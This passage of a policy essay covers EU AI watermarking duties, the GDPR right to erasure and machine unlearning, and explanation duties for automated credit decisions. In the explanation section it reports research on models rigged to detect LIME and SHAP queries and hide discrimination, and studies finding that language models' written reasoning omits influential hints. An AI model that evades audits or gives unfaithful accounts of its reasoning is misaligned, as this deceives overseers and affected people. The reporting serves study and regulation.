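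Even open detectors would be awkward to use, because each one recognises only its own company's key. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies running the same downloadable model. To check one social media post, a reader would have to use all hundred detectors. A shared way to send a text to every provider's detector would help, and signatories have promised interoperable detection by 2 February 2027.

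### Whether the feasibility clause empties the duty

The duty could hardly have covered text without the words "as far as this is technically feasible". Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, compared the published methods with the Act's four criteria and found none that met them all. Researchers had barely studied interoperability. Lisinska and Castro (2024), in *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep*, had warned that watermarking might be neither feasible nor effective for some kinds of media. If the duty had been absolute, legislators who took that objection seriously would have had to leave text out, as California did, or postpone the rule along with the high-risk duties. The clause let them require the best available mark without postponing the rule.

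Providers know far more than regulators about what is feasible, so a provider whose mark disappears after light editing or never appears in code can claim that nobody does better. Nemecek and colleagues fear that watermarking will become a "compliance ritual", in which companies apply a mark because the law requires it and nobody learns whether it works.

Their own findings suggest that the clause is not mainly to blame. It can excuse a weak signal on short texts, which no known method avoids, but not the secrecy. A company could release paired answers, or say where its watermark is switched off, without new research and without making the mark easier to remove. The code could have included both measures but includes neither.

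A feasibility clause is also supposed to become stricter as the technology improves. If OpenAI can detect 80 percent of 200-token passages, a competitor that detects only 39 percent should have to explain why. But regulators can only compare the two if both companies test the same kinds of text, with the same edits and false-alarm rate. There is no agreed protocol for this, so officials can't determine the state of the art, and each provider can keep using its own test. A committee would need some months to agree on which texts and languages such a protocol should include, but Nemecek and colleagues ran a small version with public software and two free models.

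Under Article 50(7), the Commission can adopt binding common rules on marking and detection if it finds the code inadequate. It judged the code adequate on 8 July 2026, more than a month before anyone could see how Claude's watermark would work. The AI Office has to review the code only once every two years.

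## The right to erasure and trained models

Since May 2018, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has let people require organisations to delete their personal data "without undue delay". Unlike the EU's duty to mark AI text, the article's central duty is not limited to what is technically feasible. Article 17 was written with databases in mind, and nobody has a reliable way to delete one person's data from a large AI model without retraining it.

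### A right written for databases

National privacy authorities coordinate their work through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six grounds for requesting erasure and five for refusing it. For AI, the most important grounds for a request are that the company processed the data unlawfully, that it no longer needs them, or that the person has successfully objected to their use. A company can refuse a request in order to protect freedom of expression or defend a legal claim, for example. It has one month to respond, or three if the request is complex. Companies that violate these rules can be fined up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover. Article 17 mentions cost and available technology only in a secondary duty, which requires a company that has made data public to take reasonable steps to tell others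 about the request.

An administrator can search a database for a name and delete the matching rows, but the data may survive in backups, a concern that half of the authorities in the EDPB's survey raised.

A language model stores what it learns in parameters that training keeps adjusting, rather than in database rows. A newspaper report about one person shifts many parameters a little, and later passages shift them again. Nothing records which part of the final values came from the report. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French privacy authority, calls each item's contribution "diffuse" and notes that researchers are still working on ways to trace it. Yet a model can reproduce its training data. In 2021 researchers got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to repeat hundreds of passages from its training data, some of them with names,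 phone numbers and email addresses.

### Does a model contain personal data?

If a model contains no personal data, Article 17 applies only to the dataset it was trained on. Hamburg's privacy authority took that view of large language models in July 2024. Two months later the Irish authority, which supervises many of the big American technology companies in the EU, asked the EDPB for a common position.

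The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that whether an AI model is anonymous must be assessed case by case. Personal information can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set directly from it, and the likelihood that someone could obtain that data by querying it, are both insignificant. Authorities must consider every means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, so the answer may differ between a model that anyone can download and one that only a company's employees can access.

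The Hamburg authority abandoned its earlier view at a court hearing in Cologne in May 2025, according to the law blog CR-online, although the court then allowed Meta to train on its European users' data. Before the EDPB's opinion, the law firm VISCHER (2024) had proposed a narrower test, under which a model contains personal data only if its actual users are reasonably likely to enter prompts that bring the data out. Under this test, a skilled attacker's methods would often not count. California's privacy law has covered personal information in AI systems that can output it since January 2025.

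Courts have disagreed about a similar question in copyright law, whether a model contains the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), the court held that song lyrics were physically fixed in OpenAI's models because the models could reproduce them. The same month, the High Court in London ruled against the photo agency Getty Images, finding that the weights of an image generator had never stored a copy of its works. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) contrasts the two rulings, but the facts also differed, since the London judge had seen no evidence of memorised images. The Munich court ruled for GEMA in a second case in July 2026. That judgment is not final, and OpenAI's appeal in the first case was still pending, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches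 a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026).

Data protection law can apply to a model that doesn't contain a copy of its training data. The EDPB treats both exact text about a person and inaccurate information that a model has inferred about them as personal data, so a privacy authority could follow the London court's view of copyright and still find personal data in a model.

Under the EDPB's test, a company may have to examine its model for each person who asks, because the model may have memorised a politician's biography and nothing about a plumber who appears on one web page. Searching the training data is not enough, since a model doesn't memorise everything in it. But the GDPR doesn't oblige companies to collect extra information just to identify people, and CNIL accepts that a company can often show it is unable to find someone in its model. Grasshoff, Hansen and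 colleagues (2026) warn in *Models in the dark* that companies could use this as a loophole. As a partial remedy, CNIL suggests that people can supply prompts they think reveal their data, for the company to test.

### Training again, in whole or in part

The surest way to erase someone from a model is to delete their data from the training set and retrain. Every other method is judged against this one. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines unlearning as changing a model so that it is statistically indistinguishable from one trained without the deleted data.

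Even a training run at the EU's compute threshold costs millions of dollars, so no company will repeat one for a single request. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published a cheaper method called SISA, or sharded training. The developer splits the training data at random into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. Each record affects only one model, so deleting a record means retraining only that model.

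With 20 shards, one request means retraining on 5 percent of the data. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate, because they fall in different shards. If n requests each fall at random in one of S shards, the average number of shards affected is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ⁿ)

For 20 shards and 50 requests this is 20 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), or about 18 shards.

| Requests handled together | Share of the data to retrain on, 20 shards |
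|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

A company that handled the 50 requests one at a time would retrain on 5 percent of the data fifty times, which adds up to two and a half times the whole dataset. Companies therefore need to batch requests, but the GDPR's three-month limit restricts how long they can collect them. Copies also increase the amount of retraining. If 20 websites carry the same story about someone and the copies land in random shards, a single request affects about 13 shards.

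Using more shards would help, because with 1,000 shards, 50 requests would affect only about 5 percent of the data. But each model would then learn from a thousandth of the data, and large language models get much of their ability from training on all of it. Sharding suits simpler systems, such as image classifiers, where combining the separate models' predictions by vote works well.

Developers of language models can instead remove a person's data from the dataset and wait for the next model, since they train new ones anyway. CNIL accepts periodic retraining that covers many requests, provided developers use other safeguards in the meantime if they can't retrain within the legal deadline. But older models may stay in use. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and was still offering it when it introduced its text watermark in 2026.

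### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning tries to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished model. One strict version borrows its mathematics from differential privacy, a method for limiting what a result can reveal about any one record. For every set of possible models M,

Pr(unlearned model is in M) ≤ e^ε × Pr(retrained model is in M) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. If ε is 0.1 and δ is close to zero, no outcome can be more than about 11 percent likelier for one model than for the other. Researchers can prove such guarantees for some simple models, but the methods they use on large language models generally lack them. A common one, gradient ascent, runs training backwards on the unwanted text so that the model becomes less likely to produce it. Others scramble the model's internal signals when the topic comes up, replace one fact with another, or train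 the model to reply that it doesn't know.

These methods can look successful and then fail. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite an experiment on a model that researchers had made to forget dangerous biology. Its score on a multiple-choice test fell from 64.4 percent to 29.9 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. After the researchers trained it on five more examples, taken from material it was supposed to keep, the score rose to 62.4 percent.

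That seems to show that the knowledge had never left the model. But Feng and colleagues found that tests of this kind can also add knowledge. One attack adds an optimised prompt of 100 tokens to each question. Each token comes from a vocabulary of about 32,000 and can carry 15 bits, so the prompt can carry about 1,500 bits. The correct answers recovered by the attack amount to only about 1,430 bits, so the prompt could in principle have supplied them. To check, they overtrained a copy of a small Llama model on the test questions and used the copy to optimise a prompt. When they gave that prompt to the original model, its score rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. The original had not unlearned anything, so the extra knowledge must have come from the prompt. Evaluations can therefore make unlearning look worse than it is, as well as better.

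Most benchmarks also leave out the comparison that defines unlearning. Yoon and colleagues examined four leading ones:

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Does it compare the model with a retrained one? |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Invented authors | Yes, but several later studies left this out |
| MUSE | Books and news articles | Only for privacy leaks |
| RWKU | Facts about famous people | No |
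| WMDP | Hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking | No |

RWKU comes closest to an Article 17 request because its targets are real people, but its score measures only how well a method suppresses answers. A model that refuses every question about a person scores very well. A model retrained without that person's data might score worse, because it could still guess from the surname that the person is Italian. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper et al., 2024) makes the related point that removing training data and preventing an output are separate goals, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the other.

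Neither goal quite matches the EDPB's test, which depends on what someone could extract by reasonable means. If a model's removed knowledge returns after retraining on five examples, the model would probably fail if anyone can download and retrain it, but it might pass if people can only send it questions through a company's website. A privacy authority would therefore need a third kind of test, in which attackers with realistic access try to recover one person's data. The EDPB warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence only about those attacks.

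Unlearning can harm the person who asked for it. Grasshoff and colleagues cite experiments in which an attacker queried a model before and after a deletion and used the difference to reconstruct the deleted record.

### Blocking the output instead

When retraining is disproportionate, CNIL recommends filters that stop an AI system from giving out the personal data without changing the model, provided that the filters are robust. CNIL prefers general rules, such as software that detects and masks personal details in any answer, to a blacklist of people who have objected. A blacklist itself needs protection, and gaps in the answers may reveal who is on it.

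In late 2024, ChatGPT users found that the chatbot broke off whenever it had to write certain names. One belonged to Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's privacy authority, who had reportedly asked OpenAI to erase his data. Blocking a name also affects everyone else who has it, and it can hide accurate information that the public has a right to see.

A filter is also useless once people can download the model, because they can run it without the filter. Grasshoff and colleagues use the term "models in the dark" for versions that others build from an existing model and that neither the original developer nor the public can trace. People had downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times by March 2025. Even perfect unlearning would change only Meta's own copy, and Meta has no practical way to notify everyone who has another copy.

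CNIL gives two examples of how to weigh a request. In the first, a public figure asks a company to erase them from a language model that accurately describes public figures. Retraining is very expensive, so the company can in principle refuse. In the second, an insurance model reveals how much a claimant received in a settlement, and the company must in principle offer a solution. CNIL adds that if unlearning methods improve, companies may later have to grant requests they can now refuse. This resembles the feasibility clause for watermarks, although CNIL reached its position by balancing a person's rights against a company's freedom to do business. Grasshoff and colleagues report that some legal scholars instead think Article 17 entitles people to full retraining.

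### What authorities have done

In March 2023 Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT. One of its conditions for lifting the block was that OpenAI let people have false information about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI said it couldn't correct errors in the model and offered a way to request erasure instead. The service returned in April.

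In April 2024 the campaign group noyb complained in Austria that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI had replied that it could block answers about the person but could not correct the date. In March 2025 noyb complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian. ChatGPT had falsely said that he murdered two of his sons, and had included true details such as his home town. ChatGPT later began to search the web when asked about people and stopped repeating the story, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the model still contained it.

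According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in late 2024 for training without an adequate legal basis and informing users poorly. The fine was not for failing to erase anything. A Rome court annulled it on 18 March 2026 because Italy had no jurisdiction, and did not clear OpenAI of the violations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) uses the subtitle "One Fine, Zero Survivors" to sum up the enforcement record.

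European authorities enforce Article 17 against ordinary companies. They have published more than 500 final decisions that concern it, and the Dutch authority fined a recruitment firm €6,000 for ignoring removal requests. In 2025, 32 authorities jointly investigated how organisations handle erasure. They contacted 7,943 organisations, and 764 answered. The EDPB's report, adopted in February 2026, lists seven recurring problems, including poor staff training, unclear retention periods, backups, and data that companies anonymise badly or only pretend to anonymise. AI models are not on the list, but the survey was unlikely to reveal problems with them, because most of the organisations had received no erasure requests in the previous two years and few of them train large models.

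Ireland's Data Protection Commission matters more here because it supervises many of the largest developers. Its report on five years of supervising AI, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has a section on the right to object but none on erasure.

The US has no general right to erasure, but its regulators have gone further against models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, required the photo app maker Everalbum to delete facial recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. It required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms built from children's data in 2022, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial recognition models in a December 2023 settlement. These orders did not require unlearning, because a company can simply delete the whole model.

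The EDPB says European authorities can also order the deletion of a model, if that is proportionate. Such an order is realistic for a small firm whose product depends on unlawfully obtained data. Deleting a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users over one person's request would be hard to justify, and the FTC never tried to order it for a model of that size. The power is more useful as a threat that makes developers careful about what data they collect.

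### Research, neglect and reinterpretation

Research on "machine unlearning" began before Article 17, which later helped the field grow. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang published a paper on it in 2015, a year before the EU adopted the GDPR. Feng and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues both cite the right to be forgotten as a motive, but much of the testing now concerns dangerous knowledge or invented people. The law did not give companies a strong reason to pay for a solution, because no authority had penalised a developer for failing to erase someone from a model. The exhaust limits of 1970, by contrast, came with a test that companies could run themselves.

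The lack of a tool for exact removal from large models explains why authorities don't demand it, but not the rest of their inaction. The Italian fine was overturned on a question of jurisdiction. Authorities could already require developers to honour objections before training, and to leave people enough time to object between collecting data and using them, as the EDPB suggests. They could check that companies remove people from datasets before the next training run. They could also make companies report how many erasure requests they receive and refuse, which would show whether the exceptions have become the norm.

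CNIL's guidance in effect reinterprets the right to erasure for trained models. A company should retrain the model if the cost is reasonable, otherwise filter its outputs, and reconsider when methods improve. This is sensible, since the alternatives are to ignore the right or to ban most large language models. But people are no longer guaranteed deletion, and companies decide, at least at first, what cost is disproportionate. No authority has said which unlearning method or test would be good enough that a company could no longer rely on filtering, so it is unclear how the duty would become stricter.

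Proposals to amend the GDPR would write part of this compromise into law. The Commission's draft of November 2025 would confirm that companies can rely on their "legitimate interest" to train AI, and would give people an unconditional right to object. If a company found sensitive data, such as health records, in a model, it would have to remove them. If removal took disproportionate effort, it could keep the data out of the model's answers instead.

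In September 2026, noyb's *EU Member States plan “digital expropriation” of Europeans* (2026) described a leaked text from Ireland, which held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council, and said it would put AI companies' interest in profit above fundamental rights. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes*, 2026) that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies. Schrems is campaigning against the change, but it could matter a good deal for erasure. Many erasure requests depend on showing that a company used data unlawfully or on a successful objection. If the law declares most training lawful, people will have to rely mainly on the right to object, so how much of Article 17 survives for AI training may depend on whether that right stays unconditional.

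## Legal duties to explain automated decisions

Long before lending software was called AI, many American lenders scored applicants on a points card, and a clerk could read the reasons for a refusal off the card. Some lenders later moved to models that even the developers can't interpret, which made it hard to give the accurate reasons the law still required.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

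In 1976 Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to make lenders give reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that now administers the act, details the requirements in a regulation and an official commentary. A lender normally has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific, principal reasons or say how to obtain them. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's residence was too short.

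The commentary also describes acceptable ways to pick the reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants and reports the largest shortfalls. Suppose someone gets 20 points for income when the average is 45, 15 for length of residence when the average is 25, and 30 for payment history when the average is 28. The lender would report income (25 points short) and length of residence (10 points short).

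Comparing points factor by factor is exact for a points card, where each factor adds its own score. In a machine learning model, the effect of income may depend on everything else about the applicant, so there are no separate points to compare. The commentary accepts any other method with "substantially similar" results, but doesn't explain how to judge similarity for such a model.

The CFPB's advice on such models has changed direction more than once. In a 2020 blog post, the agency saw "built-in flexibility" for AI in the existing rules. Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022) recounts that the agency later added a warning that the post was incomplete and referred readers to a circular. In that circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the agency told lenders that failing to understand their own model was no defence.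 An endnote adds that post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the decision, only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the explanations' accuracy.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) covers vague reasons for denying credit. If an algorithm rejects applicants because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.

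The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. *Federal Regulatory Developments*, from the law firm WBK, mentions several withdrawn items about AI credit models. The agency said the withdrawals were not necessarily final, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. The circulars were never binding, and the statute still requires lenders to give reasons, but the CFPB no longer tells them to validate the methods that produce those reasons.

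### The European right to an explanation

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require organisations to tell people about automated decision-making that uses their data, and Article 15 lets people ask about it. At least for decisions that Article 22 covers, the organisation must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Organisations may make these decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

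In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. Otherwise, credit agencies could have avoided these rules, because they produce the score but the lender refuses the loan.

Lawyers disagreed about whether people could demand an explanation of a particular automated decision. Only a recital of the GDPR mentions such an explanation, and in 2017 Sandra Wachter and colleagues argued that no right to one existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's software rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that she had a "genuine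 right to an explanation" of both the decision-making mechanism and its result.

The judges also said that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is a concise and intelligible explanation, and that having a complex system doesn't excuse a company from giving one. They suggested that the Austrian court might accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. Austria therefore could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

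Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was secret, not that it lacked the technology to explain it. A court-appointed expert thought the company should disclose the formula, the value it gave to each of CK's details and the ranges of data that receive the same value, so it apparently used something like a points card. The company had told CK that it weighted her data equally, and the information it supplied suggested very good credit, but the rating behind the refusal indicated the opposite. The Court of Justice required an explanation of any such discrepancy, and said that explanations must describe the procedure "actually applied". It did not say how to check whether an explanation does so when nobody can interpret the model.

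The AI Act adds a right for people whom such a ruling may not cover. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask whoever used a high-risk AI system in a decision about them for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right can apply even when a human makes the final decision, such as a manager who reads an AI ranking and then rejects a candidate. It applies only where no other EU law provides the same right.

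Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, because the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* doesn't include it among the postponed provisions. But the rules that classify hiring and credit systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. A company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before then. A rejected applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of systems, and that the legislature could have postponed the article too. The timetable doesn't settle this conflict, so people may be unable to rely safely on the right to an explanation for its first 16 months.

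| Duty | What the company must give | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| US credit rules | The principal factors it actually scored | How to identify them in a model without separate points |
| GDPR Articles 13 to 15, with Article 22 | Meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions | How to test whether the explanation is true |
| AI Act Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | How much detail, how quickly, and whether it can be enforced before December 2027 |

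The European consumer organisation BEUC wants guidelines to fill the gaps in Article 86. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it asks that companies explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and give reasons within a short deadline when they refuse to explain. A contributor to AlgoSoc doubted that Article 86 would have much practical effect, because the GDPR overshadows it and it covers only high-risk systems.

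### How LIME and SHAP work

A company that can't read its model can still question it. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues at the University of Washington published in 2016, explains one decision at a time:

1. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, for example with a lower income or a different address.
2. It asks the model to score each copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the real applicant.
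4. It fits a simple formula, in which each factor has one weight, to the model's scores. The largest weights are the explanation.

The result depends on which copies the software happens to make and on what counts as close, so two runs on the same applicant can differ.

SHAP, by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, followed in 2017. It borrows a method from game theory for dividing winnings among players who cooperate. The features of the application are the players, and the software divides up the difference between the applicant's score and the average. It reveals the features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected score, and averages over every possible order. For two features, A and B, the amount it assigns to A is

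½ × [v(A) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)]

where v is the score to expect when the software knows only the features in brackets. With 30 features there are over a billion combinations, so the software usually estimates the result or uses a shortcut that suits the type of model.

The definition of v leaves a choice. Suppose a model approves or refuses credit based on income alone, giving each applicant a score of 1 or 0, and the average score is 0.5. A second feature always equals income, but the model ignores it. An applicant with low income scores 0.

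When only the second feature is known, interventional SHAP computes v by fixing that feature at the applicant's value and drawing incomes from the whole population, so the expected score is still 0.5. Conditional SHAP draws incomes only from people who share the applicant's value. They all have low incomes, so the expected score is 0.

| What the software knows | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
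| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income | 0 | 0 |
| Second feature | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| **Amount assigned to income** | **−0.5** | **−0.25** |
| **Amount assigned to the second feature** | **0** | **−0.25** |

Both calculations are correct. The interventional version shows which features the model used, and the conditional version shows which features carry the information that led to the refusal. American credit law seems to favour the first, because a lender must report the factors it actually scored. But if the model used postcode, and postcode closely matched race, the interventional version would attribute nothing to race, while the conditional version would attribute part of the refusal to it.

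### What researchers found when they tested the explanations

To get its 0.5, the interventional version has to run the model on applicants with a high income and a low second feature, and no such people exist. LIME has the same problem, because it alters records and so runs the model on similarly unreal people.

In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest company could exploit this. They used records of about 6,000 criminal defendants, 2,000 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. For each set they built a model that decided purely by race or, for the German loans, by sex. They then trained a second program to recognise the artificial records that LIME and SHAP create, so that the system could switch to a harmless rule whenever it detected one. The explanations often named the harmless feature even though the system still discriminated against real people. LIME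 was easier to fool than SHAP.

Other researchers responded with methods that create more realistic records. In 2023, Gabriel Laberge and colleagues found that a company can also cheat without changing the model. It can choose which customers' records SHAP uses for comparison so that the amount assigned to a sensitive feature shrinks, while the selection still looks random. An auditor who can pick the records and query the model directly has a good chance of catching either trick, but an applicant who has only a letter cannot detect them.

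Honest companies have a different problem, because methods for explaining a model's decisions often disagree. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and more than four in five said they often saw this happen. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on tables, text and images, and found frequent disagreement about which features mattered most. When they showed practitioners conflicting explanations, many used rules of thumb to choose between them, such as trusting the method they knew best. A lender with conflicting explanations could therefore give the more convenient one without lying.

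The results are less bleak for credit. FinRegLab, an American research group, worked with Stanford researchers to test commercial and open-source tools on credit models. In 2022 they reported that some tools reliably identified the features behind refusals, but that no tool was best at everything and the results depended on the model and how people used the tool.

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in 2024. It applies to methods that, like SHAP, divide among the features the whole difference between a score and the average score, and explain a sum of models by adding up the models' explanations. For models as flexible as neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at some questions about the model's behaviour, such as whether a small change to a feature would raise the score.

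A model with one feature, income, shows why. An applicant scores 0.2, the average score is 0.5, and SHAP assigns the difference of −0.3 to income. Two models with these same scores both give −0.3, even if a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score in one and lower it in the other. Someone who reads the −0.3 as advice to earn more may therefore be wrong. The theorem doesn't mean that SHAP always fails, since many credit models are smoother than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, which takes one extra query in this example.

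### When the model writes its own reasons

A language model can decide an application and also write a fluent letter explaining the decision. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning is a complete account of how they reach their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. Further training on hard problems made Claude mention hints more often at first, but then stopped helping.

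Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described the standard method of carrying the one.

Both results concern older models, and the reasoning of newer ones can be quite informative. OpenAI researchers reported in December 2025 that monitors caught misbehaviour much better when they read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. Reasoning that is usually informative can help a supervisor, but it is a weaker basis for a legal notice, which has to be correct for the particular person it concerns.

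People also give inaccurate accounts of their own decisions, and the law accepts them. When a loan officer decides, the American commentary requires only that the stated reasons relate to what the officer reviewed. A model is easier to check in one way, because a tester can change one detail of an application and run it a hundred times. But no law described here requires a company to do such tests before it sends the letter.

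### Did the legal duties spread unreliable methods?

Critics of explanation duties sometimes conclude from this record that companies adopted methods that only look like explanations because lawmakers demanded explanations nobody could produce. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites a number of critics who think compliance with the AI Act depends on unsolved problems, including explainability. It also notes the complaint that there is no agreed way to measure interpretability. Neither point shows that the law caused these methods to spread.

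Some evidence suggests that legal duties to explain automated decisions rely on technical tools. In a 2022 endnote, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau recognised that some lenders might use post-hoc explanation methods to prepare the notices they send to rejected applicants. One such method, SHAP, fits American credit law unusually well. For a points-based scorecard, its interventional version gives exactly the applicant's shortfall from the average of all applicants on each factor, which is one of the methods the commentary on Regulation B already accepts. A lender that replaced its scorecard with a neural network could therefore keep sending the same kind of notice. In 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation" and presented it as an opportunity for computer scientists. Papers on explanation methods have cited the regulation ever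 since.

The dates do not fit the claim well. Ribeiro and colleagues released LIME in February 2016, two months before the EU adopted the GDPR. The American duty had by then existed for four decades without leading to similar tools, because lenders used models they could understand.

LIME was designed to help people decide whether to trust a model. In one experiment, researchers showed 27 students a deliberately bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten students trusted it before they saw the explanations, and three did afterwards. The US defence research agency DARPA announced a large programme on explainable AI in 2016 because soldiers and analysts would have to rely on AI systems. Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations and reported in 2020 that most companies used explanations to help their own engineers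 debug models, not to inform the people affected.

The growth of machine learning and the need to debug it therefore explain the invention of these methods better than the law does. The law probably influenced where companies used them, above all in lending. It may also have slowed the spread there of models that people can't interpret, since a lender that kept its points card could already explain its decisions. Nobody seems to have tested the law's influence by comparing how quickly regulated and unregulated industries adopted post-hoc methods.

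### Readable models, counterfactuals and appeals

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain unreadable ones. People can read a points card or a short list of rules directly, so they don't need a separate explanation that might misdescribe the model. Rudin rejects the common assumption that readable models are less accurate. In a 2018 contest organised by the credit scoring company FICO, Rudin's team built a readable model of loan default whose accuracy was within about one percentage point of the best unreadable ones.

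That is good evidence for data in tables, as most credit data are. It is weak evidence about systems that read job applications or medical images, where neural networks have a clear advantage. Even in credit, an applicant scored by a readable model can see that the card took off 25 points for income, but not whether income deserves that weight.

Rudin suggested two possible rules. The stricter one would ban unreadable models for certain decisions when a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would require companies that introduce an unreadable model to report how accurate readable alternatives are. The milder rule needs no new tool and would show regulators how often companies gain anything by giving up readability. For credit decisions, the only good argument against it seems to be the cost to small lenders.

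In 2017, Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to inform people without examining the model's internal workings. A lender would write, for example, "You earn £30,000; with £45,000 you would have got the loan." The lender can find this figure and check that the statement is true by querying the model. The Court of Justice's suggestion about varying the personal data comes close to this. In the two-feature example above, changing income alone reverses the refusal and changing the second feature alone doesn't, so the method identifies income.

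A true counterfactual can still mislead. Usually many changes would reverse a decision, and the company chooses which to report. It might mention a higher income and leave out that a different postcode would also have reversed the decision. A counterfactual also goes out of date when the company retrains its model. An authority could deal with much of this by requiring companies to give several counterfactuals, including any that involve features such as postcode, and to honour them for a fixed period.

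The explanation a person needs depends on what they want to do with it. Someone who suspects an error needs to see the data the company used, which the GDPR already entitles them to. Someone who wants to qualify next time needs a counterfactual, meaning a description of what would have changed the decision. Neither helps someone who suspects discrimination much, because a single refusal rarely reveals a pattern. Comparing decisions across many applicants works better, and it doesn't depend on LIME or SHAP. Regulators or researchers have to make that comparison, since applicants see only their own decisions.

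A right to contest needs the least technology, because a human reviewer can re-examine the evidence and reach a new decision without knowing why the software refused. But the reviewer must have the time and authority to disagree. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to block drivers was little more than symbolic, so the decisions still counted as automated. Contesting is also slow. CK won in an Austrian court in October 2019, and when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 she was still trying to enforce that judgment.
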